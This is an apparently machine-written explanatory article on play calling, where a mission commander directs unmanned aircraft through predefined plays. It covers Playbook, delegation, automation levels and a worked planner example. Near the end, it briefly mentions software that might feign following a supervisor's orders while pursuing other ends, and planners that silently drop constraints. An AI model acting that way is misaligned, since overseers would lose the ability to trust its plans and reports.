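# Play calling for mixed teams of manned and unmanned aircraft: how a mission commander directs autonomy

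## Mission commanders, mixed teams and the idea of a play

Play calling lets one person, the mission commander, direct several aircraft at once without steering each one. The commander calls a play, which is a team task agreed in advance, such as reconnoitring an area or suppressing air defences, and fills in a few details. Planning software then works out which aircraft should go and by what route, and the commander accepts, changes or rejects the plan. The word "play" is borrowed from team sports. Engineers developed the method mainly for military teams of manned and unmanned aircraft. The commander is responsible for the whole team's mission and may be flying one of the aircraft at the same time.

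Armed forces use the term manned-unmanned teaming for the joint operation of crewed and uncrewed aircraft. Its most prominent current form uses the collaborative combat aircraft, a semi-autonomous jet that the US Air Force is buying to fly with its crewed fighters. The service ultimately wants 1,000 of them, according to *Air Force Puts Afterburners on Drone Wingman Development* (Seck, 2026). In October 2026, an F-22 pilot gave high-level directives to one in flight, according to *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026).

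### What a commander does, and what a crew adds

*Cockpit or Command Center?*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, considers whether a pilot in the air or a command centre on the ground should direct unmanned aircraft. Drawing on military doctrine, it describes command as gathering information, choosing objectives and a course of action, turning the plan into orders and checking progress. Control is the feedback that shows the commander how the situation is unfolding. The essay favours the pilot where a mission needs quick adjustment and the command centre where many forces must concentrate on one objective. A mission commander can therefore sit in either place, but commanding from the cockpit is harder because the pilot also has an aircraft to fly.

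When a commander sends out a crewed aircraft, the crew also uses its own judgment about the mission. The Mobility Forum's *Aircraft Commander* (2024), an article for military aircrew, describes the pilot in command as an on-scene commander who must judge whether the aircraft is fit for the mission. Naval aviators also learn early that they may one day decide to refuse to fly, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Who Defines Operational Necessity?* (1998).

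Most of what a crew contributes is never stated in the order. Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, points out that a football captain doesn't have to tell the team not to shoot the opposing players, even though that might help them win, because everyone on the field already knows the rules of the game and of the society around it. The same shared background leads a good subordinate to check back on a dangerous order by saying, "I can do that but I may not come back."

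An unmanned aircraft has only the checks that its engineers built in. Miller gives two common examples. The aircraft flies back to a designated point if it loses the control signal, and it raises an alert when fuel reaches "bingo", the level at which it has to head home. Miller also wants planning software to warn the pilot before a play begins if the play will take an aircraft to that level. Until the software has such a check, the commander has to take the precautions that a crew would take without being asked.

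### Why hand control does not scale

In 2002, an unmanned aircraft could take more people to fly than a manned fighter. Miller, Funk and colleagues (2002), in *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams*, wrote that the unmanned aircraft then in use in Afghanistan were "said to require" four to five controllers each in flight. These controllers were all fully occupied with low-level control of the aircraft, its sensors or its other systems, often by joystick. The aircraft generally flew alone, and rules in the United States required other traffic to stay out of their airspace.

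The figure is second-hand, and other estimates differ. *Mixed-Initiative Control of Autonomous Unmanned Units Under Uncertainty* (Thrun, Gordon and colleagues, 2006) puts the starting point at two to four people per vehicle in its abstract and at five or more in its introduction. The argument holds for any of these ratios, because a team of four aircraft would still need somewhere between eight and twenty controllers, and none of them could be a pilot busy with another aircraft.

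Miller and colleagues regarded continuous hand control of several vehicles as beyond human attention. How many vehicles one person can handle depends on how much work each one requires, and the experiments that Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010) reviewed for the US Army in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* support this. In one, people commanding missiles while messages interrupted them could handle up to 16 before their performance declined, close to the 17 aircraft that studies of air traffic controllers had found manageable. Other studies found much smaller numbers for unmanned aircraft, and the more manual work a task required, the fewer vehicles a person could supervise. The figure of 16 is therefore not a guide to how many aircraft a fighter pilot could direct, because the missiles largely flew themselves and the participants had no aircraft of their own to fly.

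In waypoint control, the operator gives an aircraft a series of points to fly to. The operator no longer flies the aircraft by hand but still plans its route, and must set new points for every affected aircraft when the situation changes. Directing by outcome removes the route planning too. Sandia National Laboratories' *One-Control Many*, which describes a system for one operator and three to six ground and air vehicles, contrasts an instruction to "get a camera on target" with one to drive ten metres northeast and turn to face southeast.

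### Supervisory control and levels of automation

Engineers call this more distant kind of direction supervisory control. The human directs and monitors automation intermittently instead of controlling it continuously by hand. Chen and colleagues take their account of it from the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who divided the supervisor's work into five roles: planning a course of action, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the outcome. How much monitoring and intervening a task needs depends on how good the planning and instructions were, which is a large part of the reason for preparing plays in advance.

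A level of automation describes how a human and a machine divide the work of deciding and acting. The scale that Chen and colleagues reproduce has ten levels. At level 1 the human does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. From level 7 up it acts and informs the human afterwards, if at all, and at level 10 it ignores the human.

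Play calling spans several levels of this scale, sometimes within a single play. A plan that waits for the commander's approval is at level 5, while a small course correction that the software makes in flight without approval is at level 7 or above. In *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, Miller and Parasuraman (2007) proposed treating a level as a pattern of roles and authorizations attached to particular tasks. That suits play calling better than one number for the whole system.

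Human-autonomy teaming is a newer and looser term for arrangements in which people and autonomous software share tasks, information and decisions. In *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations*, Hagos, El Alami and Rawat (2024) require at least one human and one autonomous agent, with the human delegating tasks but keeping control of the overall mission. They distinguish autonomy, which can adapt and reason, from traditional automation, which follows prewritten rules. Play calling keeps the human in charge, though the word "teaming" can suggest a partnership of equals. Miller describes delegation as inherently hierarchical, with a supervisor who holds the authority and hands over part of it.

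Researchers judge these arrangements partly by how they affect the operator. Workload is the mental demand on the operator. Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next, and it can decline when software does the work. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without checking it enough. In one fault-finding experiment in the Army review, about half the participants followed a wrong diagnosis from an automated aid. Designers often respond by making the interface more transparent, so that it shows more of the planner's reasoning, assumptions and uncertainty.

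### What a play is

A quarterback in American football directs the team without controlling each player's movements. The quarterback calls a play by name, the other players know what it means, and each adapts it to what the defence is doing. Miller and colleagues took this as their model because the quarterback, like a pilot leading a mixed team, is fully occupied with their own job while directing others. By their definition, a play sets a goal and an acceptable set of behaviours for each player.

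Miller's example is the "Hail Mary", in which many players run as far downfield as they can and the quarterback throws a long pass to one of them. A Hail Mary can vary in the number of players who run downfield, their paths and the moment of the throw. A running play is not a Hail Mary, even if it gains as much ground. Naming a play therefore excludes some methods but still allows an endless variety of others.

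For aircraft, a play is a named, pre-defined team task with a goal, some settings to fill in and a limited range of permitted behaviour. Calling a play is a form of delegation, which means handing a task to a subordinate, human or machine, with chosen limits on how it may be done. The supervisor gives up some decisions but stays responsible for the outcome and keeps the authority to match, which Miller's *Delegation Architectures* puts first among the requirements of delegation. Miller and colleagues acknowledged that a commander who makes a quick call gains speed by giving up fine control over how the aircraft do the job.

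### One reconnaissance play from call to completion

Suppose a fighter pilot is the mission commander of a team with four unmanned aircraft and wants to know what is in a valley ahead. The scene is invented, but Miller and colleagues used the same kind of call to illustrate in-flight use, and the steps follow their design. As of 2002, they had built that design only as a ground-based tool for planning missions.

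The pilot calls the play "Reconnoiter" and marks the valley on a map. The area is the only setting this play requires. The pilot may add constraints, which are requirements or prohibitions, such as a deadline or an aircraft that must not take part. The automation decides whatever the pilot doesn't specify, including path and speed.

The planner then fills in the rest. This software turns a play into assigned aircraft, ordered tasks and routes. It works from a task model, a hierarchy of tasks and methods that the human and the software share. Here it might pick two aircraft, assign one half of the valley to each, and check the routes against fuel and the deadline. If no plan fits these limits, it has to report the conflict. The planner also needs the current state of the team, or it may schedule a take-off for an aircraft already in the air. Miller was still working on this problem when *Delegation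 Architectures* appeared.

The pilot receives the result as a recommended plan and can accept it, swap an aircraft, change a route or reject the whole plan. If there is time, the pilot can work down through the plan and settle details one by one, but otherwise may only be able to glance at it before deciding.

Once the pilot accepts the plan, the aircraft carry it out. A separate layer of software makes moment-by-moment adjustments and passes instructions to the flight controls, while the pilot goes back to flying and checks progress occasionally.

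Then one aircraft meets a strong headwind and can't cover its half of the valley in time. In Miller's design for live use, the planner keeps checking whether the plan can still achieve its purpose, and reports when a headwind, an equipment failure or enemy action means it can't. It then works out a new recommended plan, perhaps with a third aircraft, which the pilot also reviews. The play ends when the aircraft have covered the valley or the pilot calls them off.

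The commander's control over the team depends heavily on whether the call expressed what the pilot wanted (the first step) and whether the review was more than a formality (the third). Air combat leaves the least time for review. *Meaningful guidance of unmanned aerial vehicles in dynamic environments* notes that the tactical situation can change within minutes or even seconds, which gives a pilot with several unmanned aircraft very little time to correct plans. Giving the automation more authority would save time, but according to the same paper, it is unclear whether the pilot would then remain in meaningful control.

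### Where the idea came from

Attempts to fit automation around a busy pilot predate plays. Miller and Dorneich (2006), in *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition*, trace them to the early 1980s, when the US Air Force began work on "associate systems", software that manages information and automation to suit its user. Tasking interfaces gave users more of the initiative by letting them tell the automation what to do, in as much or as little detail as the situation allows. Miller, Michael Pelican and Robert Goldman presented one for unmanned combat aircraft at a conference in 1999, and a second paper, subtitled "Keeping the Operator in Control", followed in 2000.

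This work led to Playbook, the delegation interface that Christopher Miller and colleagues built on the sports comparison. The first version, funded by the engineering company Honeywell, offered three types of mission, and a user could get a workable plan for attacking an airfield with as few as five selections.

More money came from DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. Its *Mixed Initiative Control of Automa-Teams (MICA)* (2001) invited proposals for a four-year programme of about $65 million, with a software simulation due in April 2004 and a small hardware demonstration in June 2005. The test problems were to start with a few teams of five to ten vehicles each and grow to as many as ten teams of 20 to 30. Miller and colleagues, who worked on the programme, described its goal more modestly, as one person controlling five or more unmanned combat aircraft in a realistic simulation.

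Thrun and colleagues, another of the programme's teams, illustrated a play in which four vehicles travel in formation to a point near the target and then spread out to approach it from several angles. They demonstrated their methods in a laboratory and on the programme's shared test platform. The demonstrations showed that the software ran, but not whether a commander did better with plays than without them. Miller and colleagues conceded in 2002 that they did not yet have a simulation rich enough to test this.

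### Kinds of evidence

Research on play calling ranges from conceptual arguments to flight demonstrations, and the more realistic studies do not necessarily provide stronger evidence. A flight demonstration is the most realistic test available, but it may involve only one pilot and one unmanned aircraft, on a day the organisers chose. A laboratory experiment with students and a simple game can provide better evidence of cause and effect.

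| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Design theory | Why a design should work, and what it assumes | Whether people behave as the theory expects |
| Working software | That a planner can turn plays into workable plans | Whether a commander understands or improves those plans |
| Interface studies | What users need to see, and where a display confuses them | How much better the team performs as a result |
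| Laboratory experiments | Whether a change in the interface causes a change in speed, errors or workload | Whether trained crews under real pressure would show the same effect |
| Simulator trials | How pilots and trained operators cope with realistic missions | Reliable averages, when few people take part; the effects of real danger |
| Flight demonstrations | That radios, software and aircraft work together in the air | How often the method fails, or whether another method would do better |

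## Design theory: what a play fixes and what it leaves open

A commander can call a play by name only if the name has the same meaning for the planner. In Playbook, that meaning comes from the shared task model, which Miller and colleagues compare to the knowledge pilots bring to a briefing. When a commander announces a ground attack, trained pilots already know roughly what they will do, what the commander still has to tell them and which decisions they will make themselves in flight. The task model should give the planner equivalent knowledge.

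### The shared task model

A task model for delegation lists what the aircraft can do, because the commander will use it to give them orders, whereas human-factors specialists usually analyse a job by listing what the operator does. Miller and colleagues' published example starts with a single task, "Perform Mission", and offers three alternative methods: combat air patrol, air attack and ground attack. Every mission needs at least one, and a team generally flies only one at a time.

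A ground attack must include an ingress (the flight in), the attack itself and an egress (the flight out). It may also include suppression of the enemy's air defences. In the model, this can be done with artillery support, a decoy or an auxiliary attack. Some tasks have a fixed order. The ingress starts with takeoff, and the aircraft may then assemble before flying to the objective. Tasks also have settings, such as the location of the objective. Most have start and end times, which Miller and colleagues describe as very difficult to state in advance, especially for small tasks.

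A play is a label on one of the tasks in the middle of this hierarchy. By calling it, the commander authorises any variation of the subtasks underneath. "Ground Attack", for example, fixes the ingress, the attack and the egress, but leaves open the route and anything else the commander hasn't specified. This can leave the planner with important decisions, such as whether and how the team should deal with air defences if the commander doesn't mention them.

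The hierarchy stops at different depths for the human and the automation. The smallest task a person would want to command might be "Move to Position" or, where the job needs finer control, "Achieve Speed" with a specified value. The automation usually has to go further down, to flaps, trim tabs and fuel injectors, or at least to a level that the existing control software can execute. Miller and colleagues call these limits human primitive tasks and automation primitive tasks. The commander can't use the playbook to direct anything between them.

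### From a general model to an executable plan

Before anyone plans a mission, the task model covers everything a ground attack could involve but contains no details of a particular mission. The commander makes it specific by choosing between tasks and filling in settings. The resulting plan is partly specified, because the commander has left some decisions for later.

In principle, the commander could specify the mission in advance until no decision remained. Miller and colleagues show how absurd this would be with a plan that sets the flaps to 3.17 degrees at 27.16 seconds past 13:42. Nobody can know the right flap setting until a fraction of a second before the aircraft needs it, so in practice the only fully specified missions are records of missions already flown.

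The commander needs an executable plan that settles enough for the software to do the rest. How much it must settle depends on the planner. If the route planner needs waypoints, the plan has to contain them, while a more capable planner can start from a task near the top of the hierarchy. Miller and colleagues nevertheless often require the human to fill in settings that the software could work out for itself, such as the choice of target. The list of required settings is therefore partly technical and partly a judgment about which decisions belong to a person. As planners improve, the technical reasons for asking the commander disappear, leaving that judgment as the only reason to have a person choose the target.

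### A complete plan in five selections

The planning prototype opens with three plays: interdiction, airfield denial and suppression of enemy air defences. Clicking on "Airfield Denial" brings up a menu where the commander can have the software plan the whole task or fill it out by hand. The menu also lists the optional subtasks that are feasible at that point.

Either way, the commander must also supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The commander can mark each one on a map, and the software assigns the mark to the correct setting. After these five selections, including the play, the commander can press "Finish Plan" and leave the rest to the planner, which searches the task model for a workable combination of subtasks and aircraft.

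A commander who has more time, or trusts the planner less, can specify more of the plan before handing it over. Opening the ingress task lets the commander choose between flying in formation and flying dispersed, and set options such as altitude limits on take-off. The software presents these choices in a template with no default answers. The commander can also pick particular aircraft and keep opening lower levels of the hierarchy, down to the human primitive tasks. Meanwhile, the planner keeps checking that the plan is feasible, and can grey out options that earlier choices have ruled out.

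The figure of five selections measures only how brief an order can be. Two commanders could make the same five selections while picturing different raids. One might expect the aircraft to approach in formation after a strike on the air defences, and the other might expect them to approach dispersed, without a strike. The planner receives the same order from both commanders unless they add more detail.

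Miller and colleagues expected the right amount of detail to vary with rank and the time available. A lieutenant colonel responsible for many aircraft might work only at the top of the hierarchy, while a captain would probably want to review even the lowest levels of the plan. They compared a quick call in flight to calling a play on a basketball court, and slower planning to a time-out or locker-room session, where a team can develop new plays. Users of the prototype could not yet define new top-level plays. As of 2005, Miller had no rigorous trials of whether it improved performance.

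### Five ways to delegate

Miller's *Delegation Architectures* distinguishes five ways to give an order, each of which gives the subordinate a different duty. Naming a play is one of them.

| What the commander gives | Plain example | What the subordinate must do |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | "Put that airfield out of action." | Achieve it by any available means, or report that this is impossible |
| A full or partial plan | "Fly an airfield denial mission." | Follow the plan whatever the outcome, or report that this is impossible |
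| A prohibition | "Don't fly through this valley." | Avoid the forbidden action or situation, or report that this is impossible |
| A requirement | "Go by way of this staging point." | Include it, or report that this is impossible |
| Priorities, stated as a policy | "Reconnaissance requests matter more than routine ones." | Make the choices that score best under the policy |

A commander can combine these in one order, but a goal and a plan are easy to confuse. Suppose the aircraft bomb a runway and enemy jets can still take off from it. The aircraft have finished if their order was a plan to bomb the runway, but they still have work to do if it was a goal to keep jets from taking off.

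The Playbook prototypes that Miller described in 2005 supported plans and requirements, but not goals or prohibitions. Playbook's task model consisted of actions and left the goals behind them implicit. To accept goals, it would have had to represent goals and tasks together. Prohibitions needed a smaller change, and Miller and colleagues had already said in 2002 that Playbook should support them. Without them, a commander could make the team use a particular staging point but could not forbid it to use a particular valley.

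Whether to delegate goals or tasks is still an open question. In *Designing by Degree*, Van Tuijn et al. (2026) worked with naval experts on an uncrewed surface vessel and compared three arrangements: delegating only tasks, delegating only goals, and mixing levels of automation across the stages of a decision.

A policy suits a commander who has no single outcome in mind, or who must give instructions long before anyone can foresee the circumstances. Miller's example comes from a system that allocated radio and network capacity on a battlefield. A commander might rate the importance of requests for weather information at 0.2, but at 0.8 if the request came from a reconnaissance task and concerned data from a particular satellite for a particular division. The software checked these policy statements in order, typically from most to least specific, and applied the first that matched.

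Senior commanders could have policies too. In one of Miller's illustrations, a junior commander values a request at 0.9. The next commander up values it at 0.5 and overrules the junior. The commander above that values it at 0.7 and averages this with the 0.5 to get 0.6. Miller had not yet combined policies with plays but expected no great difficulty, because an order to carry out an important task already implies a priority for the aircraft and fuel it needs.

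An order must also specify how much the subordinate may do without asking. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, proposes seven levels of authority that resemble the ten-level scale of automation. At one level, the automation only criticises the human's plan.

In Miller's "Overfly Target" example, which sends an aircraft to photograph something, the automation might need approval to launch an aircraft but have full authority over its route. It might use the company's own aircraft freely but have to ask before using the battalion's. The rules of engagement could require human approval for any task that involves releasing weapons.

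Playbook did not yet offer this choice. According to Miller, it submitted each plan for approval either before or during execution. Approval during execution gives a commander weaker control than approval beforehand, because the commander can stop the plan only after it has begun.

### The trade-off between competence, workload and unpredictability

Broader delegation saves the commander work but makes the automation's behaviour harder to predict. Miller and Parasuraman (2007) describe a trade-off between competence, workload and unpredictability. Competence is how well the human and the automation together do the right thing in the situations they meet. Workload and unpredictability, the difficulty of foreseeing what the automation will do, are both burdens on the human. To handle a wider range of situations well, the team has to make more decisions, which add to workload if the human makes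 them and to unpredictability if the automation does. At any given level of competence, reducing one burden therefore tends to increase the other.

In the valley reconnaissance described earlier, a pilot who picks two aircraft and draws their routes knows what they will do, but has done most of the planning. Marking only the valley on the map lets the pilot go back to flying within seconds, but leaves open which aircraft will go and from which direction. Aircraft that can fly only one fixed search pattern are easy to direct and predict, but they are less competent because they will do badly in a valley that doesn't suit the pattern.

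The trade-off helps designers reason about designs, but it does not quantify how much unpredictability an extra minute of planning removes. Preparation can ease the trade-off. A crew that has rehearsed a play knows much of what the aircraft may do, so a short call leaves less uncertainty than it would for a newcomer. The crew still has to do that work, but does it on the ground, where it has more time. A better planner also helps because the commander can safely delegate larger tasks, but larger tasks can be carried out in more ways, so some of the unpredictability returns.

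*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025) describes a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, who found that workload fell and routine performance improved as automation took on more of a job. But situation awareness got worse, and so did people's performance when the automation failed and they had to take over. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The finding supports the idea that reducing workload has drawbacks, but it doesn't directly measure unpredictability, since an operator can also lose track of automation that is entirely predictable.

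### Adaptable and adaptive automation

Designers have traditionally fixed the division of work between human and machine in advance. Two alternatives let it change during use. In adaptable automation, the human decides what to delegate and when. *What to Automate* (2013) gives the example of an aircraft autopilot, whose level of automation the pilot can change at any time. In adaptive automation, the system decides how to divide the work. Play calling is adaptable, because the commander delegates nothing to the planner until he or she calls a play.

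Adaptive systems need a trigger. *Adaptive Automation* (Parasuraman et al.) lists several: an event in the mission, a drop in the operator's performance, physiological signals, a prediction from a model of the operator, or a combination. In one study it reviews, military air traffic controllers used a tool for working out descent paths. Their workload was lower when the tool came on only in heavy traffic than when it was always available. In another, participants supervised a simulated unmanned aircraft and a ground robot while watching a map for changes. They noticed more changes when software took over target identification only after they had missed too many changes than when it took over regardless of their performance.

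Miller and Parasuraman preferred adaptable automation because it is predictable. An adaptive system can take over or hand back a task when the operator doesn't expect it, and people who value their manual skills may not accept its authority to do so. Freedy, Weltman and colleagues (2007), in *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload*, warn that if a system adapts without the user's approval or knowledge, its unpredictability may outweigh the benefits of automation. Parasuraman et al. also acknowledge that several simulation studies contradict the worry about situation awareness, though it is unclear whether those results would hold in practice. Parasuraman was an author of all three papers, so their agreement isn't independent support.

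Later evidence favours adaptive automation more than this argument suggests. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming with Technology*, combined experiments published since 2000 and found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety. These studies dealt with industrial work, where an unexpected switch may do less harm than in air combat. Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008), in *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, found that predictability and accuracy each made users of adaptive software more satisfied, and that accuracy also improved their performance. A system that usually makes the right change may therefore be worth using even if it sometimes surprises its user.

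Adaptable automation has the opposite weakness, because the operator has to find time to delegate. Parasuraman et al. cite an old complaint about "clumsy" automation, which adds work when people are already busy. Their example is a crew that has to reprogram the flight computer in the last minutes of a descent because air traffic control has changed the runway. A pilot who must find and fill in a new play while under attack would have the same problem. Freedy and colleagues also list uneven workload and time lost switching between tasks as possible drawbacks of delegation interfaces. By 2007, early experiments with operators directing several robots had favoured delegation, but Parasuraman et al. considered it an open question whether the benefits would hold under high workload and stress.

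Giving the operator more choice doesn't always help. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues let operators choose how much information an automated system showed about itself. These operators used the automation no more accurately than operators with a fixed setting. The study tested choice of display rather than choice of task, so it is only indirect evidence about plays.

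Parasuraman et al. recommend a compromise, at least for early systems. The software would notice when help might be useful, then either ask permission to help or announce that it will help unless the operator objects. Only certain responses that protect the crew would start without permission. Asking permission would fit play calling well, because the software could suggest a play and let the commander decide.

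### When one name covers two expectations

Miller and colleagues argued in 2002 that the planner's representation of the available plays necessarily matches the user's, because both work from the same task model. That is true of the list of plays and subtasks. But the commander may not have the whole list in mind when making a call, and the list may not include everything the commander cares about.

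Suppose the pilot in the valley example calls "Reconnoiter" and expects the aircraft to stay far enough away that the enemy doesn't notice them. The planner sends two aircraft low along the valley floor because that gives the clearest pictures. The plan fits the definition of the play and passes every check on fuel and time. But the task model has no setting for staying hidden, so the planner can't report a conflict. A human wingman might have guessed the pilot's intent or asked about it.

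Expectations can also differ about what should happen when a play fails. In *Trust and Delegation*, Miller describes a quarterback who can't get off a Hail Mary pass and runs with the ball instead. The run serves the same purpose, and nobody had to tell him to try it. A commander might expect similar initiative from an unmanned aircraft, but if the order was a plan, the aircraft is only required to follow it or report that it can't. Any further initiative depends on what the designers built in.

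Miller responds to this kind of problem by arguing that calling a play creates something like a contract, under which the supervisor won't blame a subordinate who stays within what the order allows. If things go wrong, the supervisor can ask whether the subordinate received the order, understood its terms and was capable of carrying it out. The answers help the supervisor learn which tasks to trust the subordinate with, which is a better basis for trust than a general impression of reliability.

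An order also helps determine what the subordinate should report. Miller cites a senior anaesthetist who supervises several colleagues, reviews their initial plans and receives periodic updates, but lets them interrupt when a case departs significantly from what everyone expected. Miller (2014) extends the argument to displays in *Delegation and transparency*. If automation is to save mental effort, a person can't follow everything it does, so the delegated task should determine what the automation communicates.

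Miller concedes that this account is "a bit too rosy". Machines share little of what he calls the "backplane", the unstated background that people bring to an order. In even a moderately complex system, the explicit order and the background assumptions can combine to produce unexpected results, so delegation is "not a panacea". Miller proposes building more of that background into the software and connecting it to the plays, as with the fuel warning.

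This would catch only the problems that designers had thought to represent. In the valley, the aircraft do what the planner intended, so there is no departure from the plan to report. Miller also holds that a subordinate isn't responsible for noticing that an order fails to express what the supervisor meant, although it would be helpful if it could. That may be a fair way to assign blame, but it leaves the checking to the commander. A hurried commander is more likely to give an incomplete order and has less time to notice the mistake.

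According to Miller, another advantage of machines is that, "to date at least", they don't pretend to follow a supervisor's orders while pursuing other ends. That is a reasonable assumption about a planner that searches a task model written by its designers, but it would need separate evidence for software that learns its behaviour.

The pilot is most likely to catch the mistake in the valley by looking at the proposed route before accepting it. Miller notes that reviewing or negotiating a plan takes longer than calling a play, but gives the supervisor a better understanding of what the subordinate will do and may also produce a better result.

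## Planning software: from a play to aircraft, tasks and routes

The planner turns a play into the routes that a commander reviews before accepting a plan, and it does this in several stages. It breaks the play into tasks, discards options that violate a constraint, assigns aircraft, orders the tasks, computes routes and checks the timing. Once the aircraft are flying, it monitors the plan and replans when necessary. At each stage the planner makes decisions that the commander left open, and any of them can differ from what the commander had in mind.

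In an invented example, a crewed transport helicopter will arrive at minute 12 and can land at either of two sites. Three unmanned aircraft, A, B and C, must search its route and both sites before then. The table gives the minutes each unmanned aircraft would need for each search, including the flight there.

| Aircraft | Route | Site 1 | Site 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 8 | 7 | 5 |
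| C | 5 | 8 | 10 |

### Breaking the play into tasks

The commander calls a play, here named "Search Ahead", and fills in the route, the two sites and the arrival time. The planner can break this order down with hierarchical task network planning, which Miller and colleagues used in Playbook. It uses the methods in the task model to replace each large task with smaller ones until the control software can execute every remaining task.

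The planner first splits "Search Ahead" into three searches. For each search, an aircraft must fly to a starting point, make a pass with the camera running, transmit the pictures and fly to a holding area. Where the model offers more than one method, the planner tries one and goes back to try another if the first fails. It might start with a high pass along the route, find that cloud is forecast below that height, and switch to a low pass.

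The planner uses only the methods that engineers have put in the model. It can't save C a trip by reusing pictures that another aircraft took an hour ago, unless the model includes that as a way to search a route. This limit also protects the commander, because the plan can't contain a kind of action that nobody has reviewed.

### Ruling out what cannot work

Breaking down a play leaves many combinations of methods, aircraft and times. Playbook narrowed them with constraint propagation, which uses each restriction to rule out choices that conflict with it.

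Suppose the helicopter crew needs three minutes to study the pictures, so every search must end by minute 9. C needs ten minutes for site 2, so the planner rules out that pairing. Suppose also that only B carries the sensor needed for the route. B then can't search either site, so A must search site 2 and C must search site 1. The two restrictions leave only one possible assignment, so the planner doesn't need to compare costs.

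These tests show only that a plan is feasible given the information the planner has. Miller and colleagues likewise promise a plan that is feasible "within its constraint knowledge". If nobody has entered a new missile battery on the map, a route over it will pass every check.

### Choosing the aircraft

Without those two extra restrictions, the planner has a real choice to make. Let c(i, j) be the cost of giving task j to aircraft i, here measured in minutes. Let x(i, j) be 1 if the planner makes that pairing and 0 if it doesn't. The planner must then:

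minimise the sum of c(i, j) × x(i, j) over all aircraft and tasks

Every task must go to exactly one aircraft, no aircraft may take more than one task, and x(i, j) must be 0 for any pairing that a constraint forbids. The quantity to be minimized could also be fuel, risk or a weighted mixture. The example has only six possible assignments.

| Route | Site 1 | Site 2 | Total aircraft-minutes | Last search ends at minute |
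|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | B | 14 | 5 |
| A | C | B | 19 | 8 |
| C | B | A | 21 | 9 |
| B | A | C | 22 | 10 |
| A | B | C | 23 | 10 |
| B | C | A | 25 | 9 |

All six meet the deadline of minute 12, when the helicopter arrives. The best sends A to site 1, B to site 2 and C along the route. It uses 14 aircraft-minutes and finishes at minute 5.

This assignment has both the lowest total time and the earliest finish, but sometimes no single assignment has both. If only B can search the route and the deadline is still minute 12, two assignments remain. Sending A to site 1 and C to site 2 takes 22 aircraft-minutes and finishes at minute 10. Swapping A and C takes 25 aircraft-minutes but finishes at minute 9. A planner that minimises total time would send A to site 1, while one that minimises the last finish time would send A to site 2.

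Total time is a rough guide to fuel and wear, whereas the last finish time determines how long the helicopter crew waits for a complete picture. A commander who calls "Search Ahead" may strongly prefer one of these objectives, but unless the play has a setting for it, the engineer who wrote the planner has made the choice for every mission. The commander can still reject the plan, but can't tell from a list of aircraft and routes that a different objective would have produced a different one.

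### Ordering, routing and checking the times

Larger teams make the calculation much harder. Ten aircraft can take ten tasks, one each, in 3,628,800 ways, although standard methods find the best assignment without listing them all. When aircraft can do several tasks in a row, the order matters too, because the time needed to reach a task depends on where the last one ended. Three aircraft can divide and order ten tasks in about 240 million ways. For large problems, planning software therefore often uses a good answer that it can find quickly instead of searching for the best one.

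Route planning turns each assignment into a path that the aircraft can fly. *Challenges and Opportunities in UAS Mission and Contingency Management* (Nagarajan, Dauer and Holzapfel, 2026) describes the usual result as a series of waypoints. Each waypoint has a latitude, longitude and altitude, a time or speed, and a flight behaviour, such as circling or landing. It may also have a task, such as taking a picture. The flight plan or a separate database holds the no-fly zones, and the software can check the waypoints against them before accepting the plan.

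The planner needs travel times to assign aircraft, but the exact times depend on routes it hasn't computed yet. Suppose the table's four minutes for A to search site 1 came from a straight-line estimate, and a detour around a no-fly zone raises it to ten. The assignment that looked best now takes 20 aircraft-minutes, while sending A along the route, B to site 2 and C to site 1 takes 19, so the planner should switch. To avoid keeping the worse assignment, a planner can compute every possible route first, which takes more calculation, or redo the assignment whenever a route turns out much longer than expected.

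In the last step before the commander sees the plan, the planner checks for conflicts between aircraft. Two routes may cross at the same height and time, or two aircraft may need the same radio channel. The planner can separate crossing routes by altitude or delay one of the aircraft, but a delay changes the finish time, so it must check the deadline again.

### Why the helicopter gets a proposal

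The planner needs a route for the helicopter to work out where C should search, and it can compute that route itself. The three unmanned aircraft load their routes into their flight controls once the commander approves the plan, but the helicopter's route goes to its crew as a proposal.

As pilot in command, the helicopter's pilot may refuse a route that the mission commander has approved. The crew may know about problems that aren't in the planner's data, such as ice on the rotor blades, an engine that is running hot or a passenger who can't tolerate a rough descent. The mission commander can order the helicopter to one of the sites, but the crew still judges how to fly there and whether it is safe to do so.

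The plan should therefore treat the helicopter's route as unsettled until the crew answers. If the crew chooses another valley at minute 6, C will have searched the wrong one. C finished at minute 5 and can search again, but it has only six minutes. Sending the proposal before C sets out would avoid the wasted search, and any objection from the crew could then become a constraint on the whole team's plan.

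### The Playbook planner of 2002

Miller and colleagues called Playbook's planner the Mission Analysis Component. When a commander left a plan unfinished, it could choose among the possible ways to complete it by how much of the team's resources each would use. Specialised tools, such as a route planner, could do part of the planning. The commander could then view the result as a timeline for each aircraft and undo earlier choices.

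The planner must follow the commander's instructions or report a conflict. This rule helps the commander keep control, because without it the planner could drop a difficult instruction without warning and return a plan that looks complete.

Some planners instead relax constraints when they can't find a solution, an approach that Nagarajan and colleagues trace to work from 1998. In the helicopter mission, such a planner might offer a search that ends at minute 13. That could be more useful than only reporting failure, since the helicopter might be able to slow down. But the commander would need to know which constraint the planner had relaxed and by how much.

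### IMPACT and its route software

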